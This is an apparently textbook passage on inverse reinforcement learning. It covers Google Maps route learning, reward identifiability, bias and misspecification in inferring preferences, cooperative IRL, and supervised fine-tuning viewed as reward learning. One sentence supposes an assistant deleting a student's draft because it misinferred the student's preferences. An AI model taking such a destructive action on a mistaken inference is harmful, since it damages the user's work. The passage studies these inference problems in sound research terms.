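Barnes and colleagues used IRL to learn which routes drivers prefer in Google Maps. It was then the largest published use of IRL on a real task. The road network has about 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips, and the largest reward model had 360 million parameters, including a separate adjustment for every road segment. Training the final version took 1.4 years of GPU time, split across many GPUs.

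For route planning, a reward has a practical advantage over a policy because Google can calculate the reward for each road segment once, store it, and use fast search software to find the best route between any two places. A learned policy would have to run again at every turn of every requested route, which would be too slow.

The baseline picks the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The table shows how often the suggested route exactly matched the one people took and how much the two overlapped.

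| Trips | Exact matches: hand-tuned | Exact matches: IRL | Overlap: hand-tuned | Overlap: IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | 42.8% | 49.6% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Two-wheelers, nine cities | 44.8% | 55.6% | 71.5% | 75.9% |

Barnes and colleagues report that exact matches rose by 15.9% and 24.1% relative to the hand-tuned system. The overlap improved less, so many of the new exact matches probably came from fixing small differences in routes that were already nearly right.

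The choice of IRL method made little difference in tests of driving in nine cities. Maximum-entropy IRL matched 50.1% of routes exactly, a Bayesian method matched 49.9%, and the researchers' own algorithm matched 50.3%. Their algorithm, which considers all routes for the first ten steps and assumes the single best route after that, also trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, thinking carefully about the next few turns and only roughly about the rest. The size of the reward model mattered much more. When the reward was a simple weighted sum of road features, the same algorithm matched only 45.5% of routes.

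The large model also learned to correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model raised that segment's reward until the route went through it. This improves the directions, but it means the reward reflects map corrections as well as drivers' preferences. Models trained in one region also did worse in others, which limits how far a reward can transfer even when the task stays the same.

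The trips came from people who had navigation switched on, so many drivers were presumably following a route that Google had suggested. Accepting a suggested route doesn't show that the driver preferred it, any more than leaving AI phrasing in an edited draft shows that the writer preferred that phrasing. Barnes and colleagues filtered out trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths, but these filters can't remove ordinary trips in which the driver just followed the suggestion.

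## Does behaviour determine a reward, given that people make mistakes?

A reward can predict what people do without being the reward they act on, which matters to any developer who wants more than imitation. Several rewards may fit the behaviour equally well even when the learner knows exactly how the person chooses, so the reward is not identifiable. The learner may also be wrong about how the person chooses, which is called misspecification.

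### Different rewards, same behaviour

As on the two-lane road, a reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits anything a perfect expert might do. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) notes that the same is true of any other constant reward. The Boltzmann model rules out constant rewards, because under it someone with nothing to gain would choose at random. But it leaves a subtler ambiguity called potential shaping.

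To shape a reward, give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for every move from s to s′:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Entering a state with a high potential now earns a bonus, and leaving it brings a slightly larger penalty, which makes up for the discounting in between. For example, a driver can go straight to work, which earns 9, or stop at a bakery on the way. The leg to the bakery earns 1 and the leg from there to work earns 10. With γ = 0.9, the bakery route is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. The bakery has a potential of 10, and every other place has a potential of 0.

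| Reward | Home to bakery | Bakery to work | Whole bakery route | Straight to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Shaped | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The driver mostly values arriving at work with breakfast under the original reward, but only getting to the bakery under the shaped one. The bakery route is better by 1 under both rewards, so a Boltzmann driver with κ = 1 stops there on 73% of mornings either way, and observing more mornings won't distinguish the two rewards. The h terms that AIRL separates from the rest of its reward are a potential of this kind.

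In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which rewards a learner cannot tell apart even with unlimited data and a correct model of the person.

| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| A perfect expert's policy | Anything that leaves the same actions best |
| The policy of a Boltzmann or maximum-entropy expert | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
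| Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards for moves that can't be reached |
| Boltzmann comparisons of parts of trajectories | Only rewards for impossible moves |

An expert who never makes mistakes tells us the least about the reward. If a perfect driver stops at the bakery every day, we learn that this route is better, but going straight to work could be worth 9.9 or −1,000. A Boltzmann driver stops on 73% of mornings if the bakery route is better by 1 and on 88% if it is better by 2. As with comparisons, we can therefore infer how much worse it is to go straight to work from how often the driver does it.

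In the bakery example, asking the driver to compare the leg to the bakery with the leg from there to work would help distinguish the two rewards. Comparing whole trips would not, because both rewards give each trip the same total. But comparing legs requires people to judge part of a trip without thinking about where it leads, and it seems optimistic to assume they can.

### When the ambiguity does harm

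The ambiguity is harmless if the developer wants a policy for the same task in the same environment. Every reward that fits a Boltzmann or maximum-entropy expert ranks all policies in the same order, so it doesn't matter which reward the learner finds. The rewards that fit a perfect expert share only their best policies. They may rank two mediocre policies differently, which matters if training stops before reaching a best policy.

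A new environment is another matter. Suppose a road has a traffic jam half the time, and behaviour shows that taking it is worth −5 on average. The learner can't tell how that −5 divides between jammed and clear days:

| Reward if jammed | Reward if clear | Average when jammed 50% of the time | Average when jammed 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −5 | −9 |
| −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| 0 | −10 | −5 | −1 |

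All three rewards predict the same behaviour today, but if traffic gets worse, the last one makes the road more attractive. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose an action's outcome probabilities change. For any average value, some reward fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that value in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that can vary with an action's outcome, so a developer who knows that the reward depends only on the state and the action can rule this problem out.

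A reward changed by potential shaping, by contrast, still predicts the same behaviour as the original if the roads change, but not if the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.5, the bakery route is worth 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 under the original reward and 10 under the shaped one. An impatient driver with the original reward would stop at the bakery on 5% of mornings, while the shaped reward still predicts 73%.

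Suppose a patient driver and an impatient one share the same reward, and the bakery route is better by 1 for the patient driver but worse by 3 for the impatient one. The gap of 4 must come from the second leg, which is the only part they discount. Their discount factors differ by 0.4, so the second leg is worth 4/0.4 = 10, which rules out the shaped reward. The reward is then known except for an amount that could be added equally to both ways of leaving home, which never affects a choice.

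Cao and colleagues prove a general version for maximum-entropy experts. They first show that a single policy π fits one reward for every function v one might choose:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here λ is the weight on entropy and v is the value of being in each state. A task with 100 states and four actions in each has 400 rewards to find, and the policy leaves 100 of them free, one for each state. Observing the policies for the same reward under two discount factors, or in two environments, determines all 400 up to a single constant, as long as the two settings differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the settings don't differ enough if shaping the reward one way in the first and another way in the second can produce identical results.

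Settings that barely differ are of little use in practice. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the gap between the two drivers would be 0.1 instead of 4. Mismeasuring that gap by 0.1 would put the estimated value of the second leg at 0 or 20, whereas the same error with the original pair would move the estimate by only 0.25. The learner also has to know both discount factors and that the two drivers want the same thing, so it is safer to observe one person in two cities than two people in one city.

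### Is it a preference or a mistake?

All of this assumes that the learner knows how a person turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person's behaviour π comes from a reward R and a planner p, where the planner is whatever turns the reward into actions, including every bias and lapse. In symbols, p(R) = π.
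2. An observer sees only π. Even someone who could predict the person's every action would not thereby know p and R separately.
3. For any reward whatever, some planner produces the observed behaviour. The proof takes one line: let the planner ignore the reward and always output π.
4. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't pick out the true pair, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as a pair can be.
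5. Inferring what someone wants therefore takes assumptions about people that no observation of behaviour can supply.

For example, a guest at a party eats nearly a whole bowl of chips. The first three rows below are the absurd pairs, and the last is what most people would suspect.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What a helpful host would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the guest does, 0 for anything else | Refill the bowl |
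| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the guest does, 0 for anything else | Stop the guest eating |
| Indifferent | Does the same thing whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| Plausible | Has trouble stopping | Positive for a few chips, negative for the whole bowl | Move the bowl out of reach |

Inviting the guest to more parties would not help, because each explanation can be adjusted to fit whatever the guest does next. A second environment helped with the bakery because the learner knew how the drivers planned. The host has no safe compromise either. If the host knows nothing about how the guest plans, then whatever the host does, the guest might have a reward under which the host falls short by at least half as much as the worst possible host could.

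The fourth premise is surprising because a preference for simplicity usually makes this kind of inference possible. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits produces the behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. Adding a line or two to a program for the behaviour is enough to build each of the three absurd pairs. This depends on the programming language, since a contrived one could make any pair short, but it holds for languages in which steps such as "take the maximum" are brief.

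They conjecture, but can't prove, that the true pair is more complex. They argue that a realistic planner has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating preferences from errors. These are reasonable grounds for the conjecture, though a short theory that nobody has thought of could still exist.

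The argument doesn't need the conjecture. Reversing both parts of the true pair gives a person who wants the opposite of what they really want and always plans to get the worst result by that reversed standard. This pair predicts the same behaviour and is only a minus sign longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a reward from its negative, and confusing the two is nearly the worst possible mistake.

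### Assumptions, learned biases and known biases

People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and how sensibly they behave. We could give a learning system such assumptions too, and the methods in the previous section already make some. Boltzmann choice, for example, rules out the anti-rational guest, but it also rules out real biases.

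*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that attributes this behaviour to a weakness for short-term pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that conclusion could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

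Shah and colleagues therefore try to learn the biases from data. They use a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. In one version, they train the network on tasks where they know the person's reward. They then keep the network fixed and adjust the reward on new tasks until the network's output matches the person's behaviour. In a second version, they don't know any of the rewards, so they first train the network to plan well, then adjust the network and the reward together. Both versions assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and the second also assumes that they plan fairly well.

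The researchers tested this on simulated people moving around small grids. Some planned perfectly, some were short-sighted or gave in to temptation, and some misjudged risks. Each type came in two forms, one of which also chose with Boltzmann noise. The table shows the reward earned by acting on the inferred preferences, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over the six types.

| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
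|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate a perfect planner | 87 | 47 |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann planner | 75 | 85 |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 87 | 92 |
| Planner learned with the reward, starting from good planning | 87 | 86 |
| Planner learned with the reward, starting from scratch | 3 | 3 |
| Exact planning calculation, assuming near-perfect choices | 96 | 48 |

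The row for starting from scratch supports the argument about planners and rewards, because the method learns almost nothing without some assumption that people plan well. Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because the network is only an approximate planner, and they judge that the resulting loss outweighs the gain from learning the biases. That is true for people without noise, where the exact calculation does better even though most of these people are biased. For people with noise, the exact calculation fails badly and the learned planners do much better. So learning the biases looks more worthwhile than the paper's summary suggests, at least on small grids with thousands of demonstrations.

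A developer who already knows someone's bias may even learn more about their preferences than they would from a rational person. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes two drivers, one who likes to go fast and one who likes to go slowly. If both plan well, the same manoeuvre is best for both in the traffic they face, so watching them reveals nothing about which speed they prefer. If they are short-sighted, the one who likes speed starts to overtake on the right while the other merges and stays in lane, so their behaviour reveals their preferences.

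Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality at various strengths in small random environments. For every kind except a distorted sense of gains and losses, there was some strength at which a learner that knew the bias inferred the reward better than it could from a rational person. Many other strengths made inference worse, and real people's biases don't necessarily have a helpful strength.

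Treating a biased person's mistakes as random noise could give the learner worse results than ignoring the person's behaviour altogether. A learner that knew the type of bias, but only roughly how strong it was, still did better than one that assumed noise.

Both studies used simulated people because researchers need to know the true reward to check an inferred one. They could learn a real person's reward only by interpreting something the person did or said, which raises the original problem again.

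### How wrong can the model of people be?

No model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour will be exactly right. As Skalse and Abate point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a full account would settle many of the main questions in psychology. So it matters which errors in the model make the inferred reward wrong. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they answer this for the three usual models, again assuming unlimited data.

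| Learner's model | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still give the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann | Any, if people take the best actions most often and every action sometimes | A wrong κ |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

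The exact exponential formula is the least secure part of the Boltzmann model, but it matters little if the developer only needs to know which policy is best. A wrong κ only rescales the rewards, as in the earlier route example.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. The paper proves that if the learner's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the learned reward can't be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true reward. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had supposed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward.

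The bakery example shows how this happens. Suppose the driver has the original reward but a discount factor of 0.89, so the bakery route is worth 9.9 against 9 for going straight to work. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can fit this with any reward that makes the bakery route worth 9.9. It could choose 0.9 for the first leg and 10 for the second, which is nearly right. It could also choose −179.1 and 210, since −179.1 + 0.9 × 210 = 9.9. At the driver's true discount factor, that second reward makes the bakery route worth only 7.8, so going straight to work scores higher even though the driver prefers the bakery.

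This is an unusual worst case. For an error of 0.01 to produce the wrong advice, the learner had to settle on a reward of 210 when everything the driver cared about was worth 10 or less. A penalty on large rewards would lead it to the sensible answer. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of these results, provided the true reward is still allowed. The theorem shows that no guarantee can cover every possible reward, but it doesn't establish how large the error usually is. But published estimates of how people discount the future vary a good deal, so errors much bigger than 0.01 are likely.

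Small errors in the observed behaviour cause a similar problem. Someone who slightly likes an outcome and someone who slightly dislikes it both choose almost at random, so a small error in observing their behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate show that excluding weak preferences doesn't restore the guarantee.

For a wrong model of the environment, they use a grid where the ground may be slippery. Someone who steps right on slippery ground moves directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The first reward gives 1 for any rightward move and −1 for any leftward move. The second gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. On slippery ground, stepping right averages 1 under both rewards, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. On firm ground, the two rewards are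 opposites. A learner that is wrong about the ground could therefore infer that someone who likes going right wants to go left.

### What drivers believe about route B

People plan with their own beliefs about the environment, which may be wrong even if the learner's are right. In the earlier route example, the shares of drivers on toll routes A and C and toll-free route B implied that avoiding a toll was worth 7.2 minutes to them. Now suppose drivers wrongly think B takes 25 minutes when it actually takes 30.

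The comparison between A and C doesn't involve B, so the weight on a minute is still −0.0805. But A now seems only 5 minutes faster than B, which is worth 0.402 instead of 0.805. A is still 1.25 times as popular as B, a difference in reward of 0.223, so the weight on a toll must be 0.223 − 0.402 = −0.179.

| | Drivers think B takes 30 minutes | Drivers think B takes 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per minute | −0.0805 | −0.0805 |
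| Weight per toll | −0.582 | −0.179 |
| Price of a toll | 7.2 minutes | 2.2 minutes |
| Share who would pay a toll to save 5 minutes | 46% | 56% |

In the last row, drivers choose between two new roads whose travel times they know. A learner that uses the map's times would predict that most drivers take the free road, when most would pay for the other. Both columns reproduce the original shares exactly, so more trips on the same three routes would never expose the mistake, but asking a few drivers how long they think B takes would expose it.

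Here, each minute by which drivers misjudge B moves the inferred price of a toll by only one minute, because the model has just two weights and cannot represent a reward of 210. This proportional error seems closer to what usually happens than the worst cases in the theorems, although a price more than three times too high is still a serious error.

Edits raise the same difficulty. A user might delete the date from an email because they think the recipient already knows it. A learner that doesn't account for this belief will infer that the user prefers emails without dates.

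### When the demonstrator is teaching

All the methods so far assume that a person giving a demonstration is doing the task as well as they can. A person who knows that a machine is watching may also be trying to teach it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which a person and a robot share one reward but only the person knows what it is. The person's actions earn reward directly, and the robot can also learn from them what to do later.

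In one of their examples, a person makes office supplies and then a robot takes over. The person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48, and the robot initially allows for any paperclip value from 0 to 1, with a staple worth 1 minus that value.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
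|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

Demonstrating a task as well as possible can be a poor way to teach it. Someone who was only doing the job would make two paperclips. The robot would infer that paperclips are worth more than staples, probably a lot more, and make 90 paperclips. If the person instead makes one paperclip and one staple, they lose 0.04 in value but gain 3.2 from what the robot does next. Making one of each is the better choice whenever a paperclip is worth between 0.446 and 0.554.

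A robot that doesn't realise the person is teaching will conclude that paperclips and staples are worth exactly the same, because only then would a perfect worker make one of each. It still makes 50 of each, which is right, but it is now certain of something false and has no reason to ask further questions. If its next job is to make either 90 paperclips or 92 staples, it will choose the staples, worth 44.2 to the person, over the paperclips, worth 46.8. A robot that understood the lesson would know only that a paperclip is worth between 0.446 and 0.554, and could see that it was worth asking before it chose.

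Teaching can still help a robot that assumes the demonstrator is only trying to earn reward, if the teacher takes that assumption into account. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with a robot that used ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. An expert who went straight to the best spot taught the robot little beyond where that spot was. A teacher who visited both good spots gave it a better estimate of the whole reward, and the robot did better afterwards.

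An email that someone sent last month was written to do the job, so the usual assumption fits it fairly well. But people may exaggerate when they write a sample to teach an assistant what to do. Similarly, a driver who would go up to 12 minutes out of their way to avoid a toll might take a 20-minute detour to show a new navigation system that they dislike tolls. If the system treats that detour as an ordinary choice, it will later send the driver on 18-minute detours when they would rather pay the toll.

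## Does supervised fine-tuning already contain a reward?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behavioural cloning for text. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is also a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, so a model fine-tuned on demonstrations provides a reward for every token as well as a policy. A developer could use this reward to keep improving the model by reinforcement learning without collecting any comparisons. But the reward comes from the same demonstrations that the model has already learned to imitate, so it isn't obvious what more the model could learn from it.

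### Turning log-probabilities into rewards

As before, writing text is a decision process in which the state s is the text so far and the action a is the next token. Here, rewards for later tokens count as much as rewards for earlier ones (γ = 1).

Before choosing a token, a language model gives each candidate a number, its logit. Write Q(s, a) for the logit and define

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summing over all tokens a

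The model's log-probabilities are then log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is Boltzmann choice with Q as the value of each token. Inverse soft Q-learning, the method of *IQ-Learn* (2021), works backwards from these values to a reward. If the value of a token is its own reward plus the value of the state it leads to, then

r(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1})

For a fixed policy, each Q corresponds to exactly one reward, so the learner can search for Q directly and doesn't need a separate round of reinforcement learning for each candidate reward. With no extra penalty on the rewards, it maximises the following, averaged over the expert's texts:

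Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s₀)

The sum is the total reward of the expert's text, and V(s₀) does the job that log Z does in maximum-entropy IRL. Adding and subtracting V(s_t) inside the sum gives

Σ [Q(s_t, a_t) − V(s_t)] + Σ [V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s₀)

Every term in the first sum is a log-probability. In the second sum, every V between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to V(s₀) minus the value of the finished text. That last value is zero because nothing follows the finished text, and V(s₀) cancels too. This leaves Σ log π(a_t | s_t), which is exactly what SFT maximises.

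Suppose the assistant can open an email with "Hi" (logit 2) or "Dear" (logit 1). After "Hi", it can write "Maria" (logit 3) or "all" (logit 0), and then it stops.

| Token | Q | V before | V after | Reward (Q − V after) | Log-probability (Q − V before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi" | 2 | 2.313 | 3.049 | −1.049 | −0.313 |
| "Maria" | 3 | 3.049 | 0 | 3.000 | −0.049 |
| Total | | | | 1.951 | −0.362 |

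The totals differ by V(s₀) = 2.313, which is the same for every possible reply to this prompt. The log-probabilities are therefore the rewards after potential shaping, with V as the potential, so both lead to the same best policy.

For single tokens, though, the two columns are very different, and the demonstrations don't determine which is right. Adding 5 to both logits after "Hi" leaves every probability unchanged, but the reward for "Hi" falls to −6.049 and the reward for "Maria" rises to 8. Because SFT depends only on the probabilities, it determines the total reward of each whole text, up to a constant for the prompt, but not how that total is divided among the tokens. Li and colleagues correctly call the result a dense reward, but the division among tokens comes from their choice to use the log-probabilities.

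*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already shown that inverse soft Q-learning for text amounts to maximum likelihood plus a regularising term that links the values of successive states. Without that term, the method reduces to plain SFT.

### Why the raw reward favours short answers

The SFT model is the best policy for its own reward only if the objective includes an entropy bonus, as in maximum-entropy IRL. Without the bonus, the best policy always writes the single most probable text, which is often very short. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token can only lower the total. A good answer of 50 tokens, each with probability 0.9, totals −5.3. If the SFT model stops immediately just 5% of the time, the empty answer totals −3.0, which is higher. The other 95% is spread over many longer answers, each improbable on its own.

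Li and colleagues deal with this by subtracting a baseline:

r̂(s, a) = log π_SFT(a | s) − log π_half(a | s)

Here π_half is a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT. This log-ratio reward is positive for tokens that became more likely in the second half of training and negative for those that became less likely, so an answer no longer scores lower just because it is longer. A much earlier checkpoint makes the rewards large and noisy, while a later one differs little from the final model.

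The paper's method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, starts from the final SFT model and has it write responses to the same prompts. REINFORCE is one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. For each token, it adds up the rewards from that token to the end of the response, then raises the token's probability if the sum is positive and lowers it if the sum is negative, in proportion to the sum's size.

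The researchers illustrated the reward with a question about Eliza, who earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times that for overtime, and works 45 hours. The correct answer computes overtime as 5 × 1.2 × 10 = 60, for a total of $460. They changed this to 5 × 2.2 × 10 = 110, for a total of $510. The first "2" in "2.2" got a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens barely changed. The wrong total also got a lower reward than the right one, although it follows correctly from the earlier mistake. Token-level credit should behave this way, but this is one example, with an error the researchers planted.

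### Gains over SFT and SPIN

SPIN, from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), is the main alternative to DITTO that also uses only demonstrations. Like DITTO, it trains the model in rounds to prefer each demonstration to the model's own response, but it uses a large dataset instead of a handful of one person's texts. In the original SPIN experiments, one round did about as well as DPO with 62,000 extra comparisons, and a second round did better on most benchmarks.

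Li and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a dataset with many responses written by other language models. They used GPT-4o to compare each method's responses with those of the SFT model, so a 50% win rate means no improvement. MT-Bench scores range from 1 to 10.

| Model | AlpacaEval: SPIN / Dense-Path | Arena-Hard: SPIN / Dense-Path | LIMA: SPIN / Dense-Path | MT-Bench: SFT / SPIN / Dense-Path |
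|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.2% / 60.6% | 53.3% / 62.5% | 53.0% / 62.7% | 5.74 / 5.81 / 6.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55.5% / 57.3% | 51.4% / 55.2% | 57.5% / 59.8% | 6.83 / 6.98 / 7.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.3% / 61.0% | 55.0% / 60.7% | 53.0% / 59.3% | 5.23 / 5.45 / 5.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.6% / 66.7% | 54.7% / 58.9% | 58.7% / 66.8% | 5.32 / 5.47 / 5.54 |

The gains are moderate but consistent, and they disappear without the baseline. For instance, Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard drops from 62.5% to 46.4%, which is worse than SFT.

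Giving each token its own reward mattered less than the paper's title suggests. In another version, every token received the total reward for the whole response. For Llama and Gemma, this version came within about 2.5 points of the full method on all three win rates, but for Mistral it did worse than SFT. In plain REINFORCE, both versions change the policy in the same direction on average, because a token can't affect the rewards of the tokens before it, but the token-level version is less noisy.

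### Where can the gain come from?

Both checkpoints come from the pretrained model and the 100,000 demonstrations, so a reward computed from the checkpoints can't contain any information about the expert beyond what the demonstrations contain. If the new policy beats SFT, the improvement must come from on-policy training, in which the model is trained on its own outputs, or from information already in the pretrained model.

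One way this can work is extrapolation. Suppose the halfway checkpoint writes the short, medium and long emails with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the final SFT model writes them with probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. If we run reinforcement learning on the difference, with a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the SFT model, the optimal probabilities are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, which is another step in the direction SFT was already moving. The extra step is right if the expert writes short emails 60% of the time, because SFT had stopped too early, but it overshoots if the expert writes them 50% of the time. With a KL weight of 0.1, the optimal probability of the short email rises to 98%. Li and colleagues used a weight of 0.00001, so their good results must depend on stopping training long before the optimum.

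They also support trusting the reward with a theorem that its error is at most proportional to the policy's error. However, the theorem measures error against the reward that goes with a perfect imitation of the expert, and in their proof that reward is the one that minimises a penalty on rewards, whoever the expert is. If the penalty is the sum of squared rewards, that reward is zero everywhere. GAIL's reward also becomes uninformative when its discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy from the expert.

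### A model that has seen the answer

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) makes more direct use of the model's existing knowledge. Its method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses one model as both student and teacher. The student gets only the prompt and writes a response. The teacher also gets an expert's demonstration, with an instruction to answer in its own way. As in hindsight self-distillation from chats, training moves the student's predictions for each token of its response towards the teacher's.

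If the expert's email to Maria goes straight to the new meeting time but the student's opens with "I hope you are well", the teacher gives that phrase a lower probability than the student did, so the student learns to write it less.

The method has a reading as inverse reinforcement learning. Under a KL penalty, a reward equals the log-ratio of the best policy to the current one, up to scale and a constant. Nobody has the best policy, so Shenfeld and colleagues put the teacher in its place. This is their in-context assumption: a model that has seen a demonstration c behaves approximately like the best policy within reach of the current one. The reward for a response y is then

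r(x, y, c) = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x)

They checked the assumption on ToolAlpaca, a set of tasks that require the right call to a software tool. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 42% of the tasks without a demonstration and 100% with one. Since each demonstration contains the right call, the model could have scored 100% by copying, so the researchers read 50 of the teacher's chains of reasoning and found all of them valid. The teacher also stayed fairly close to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT.

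These results show that the teacher is competent and doesn't change its behaviour much, but not that it is the best policy for anyone's reward. The difference between competent and optimal hardly matters on a task with one right answer. It could matter a good deal with emails, because one brief email isn't enough for a model to infer whether the writer likes brevity or was in a hurry.

### Learning a task without losing others

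Fine-tuning a model on a new task often damages abilities it already had. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on three tasks separately. They measured its accuracy on the new task and its average score on six general benchmarks, which was 65.5 before training.

| Method | Science: new / general | Tool use: new / general | Medicine: new / general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
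| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair on general prompts | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT learned more than SFT and forgot much less. SFT damaged instruction-following most. After training on science questions, the IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 35.3 with SFT and to 66.8 with SDFT. When one model learned the three tasks in sequence, SDFT kept the earlier skills, while SFT began to lose each one as soon as the next task started.

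Training the student on a fixed set of the teacher's responses worked better than SFT but not as well as SDFT, so the teacher's responses and practice on the student's own responses both helped. The benefit also depended on how well the model could already use a demonstration. On the science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but it did 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion.

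The model's existing knowledge mattered most when the demonstrations left something out. Olmo 3 7B Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 31.2% on the medical questions. SFT on demonstrations with no worked reasoning shortened its responses by 29% and lowered its score to 23.5%. SDFT kept most of the reasoning, which can't have come from the expert's demonstrations, and raised the score to 43.7%.

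SDFT takes about four times as long to train as SFT. Because the teacher is given context that the student isn't, the student also picks up odd habits, such as opening with "Based on the text…" when there is no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevents this.

A related method has done much worse over a sequence of tasks. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which the teacher sees a correct attempt or feedback instead of an expert's demonstration. They compared it with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that here rewards only correct final answers. Each model learned mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the first stage, SDPO scored 56.4% in mathematics and GRPO scored 44.7%. After the last stage, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score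 was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any training. GRPO finished above its starting point in every area.

So training on the model's own outputs doesn't prevent forgetting by itself. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the forgetting to the teacher, which is usually a slowly updated copy of the student. If the teacher changes too quickly, it picks up the student's errors and passes them back as training targets. With the fastest-changing teacher, performance fell to nearly zero after the third task. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-distillation, suggests that the method causes less forgetting than SFT but more than reinforcement learning with a single final reward. That would reconcile the two papers, but Robert and Qader also note that SDPO's developers found that it caused less forgetting than GRPO, and nobody has resolved the disagreement.

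### A likelier token isn't always a better one

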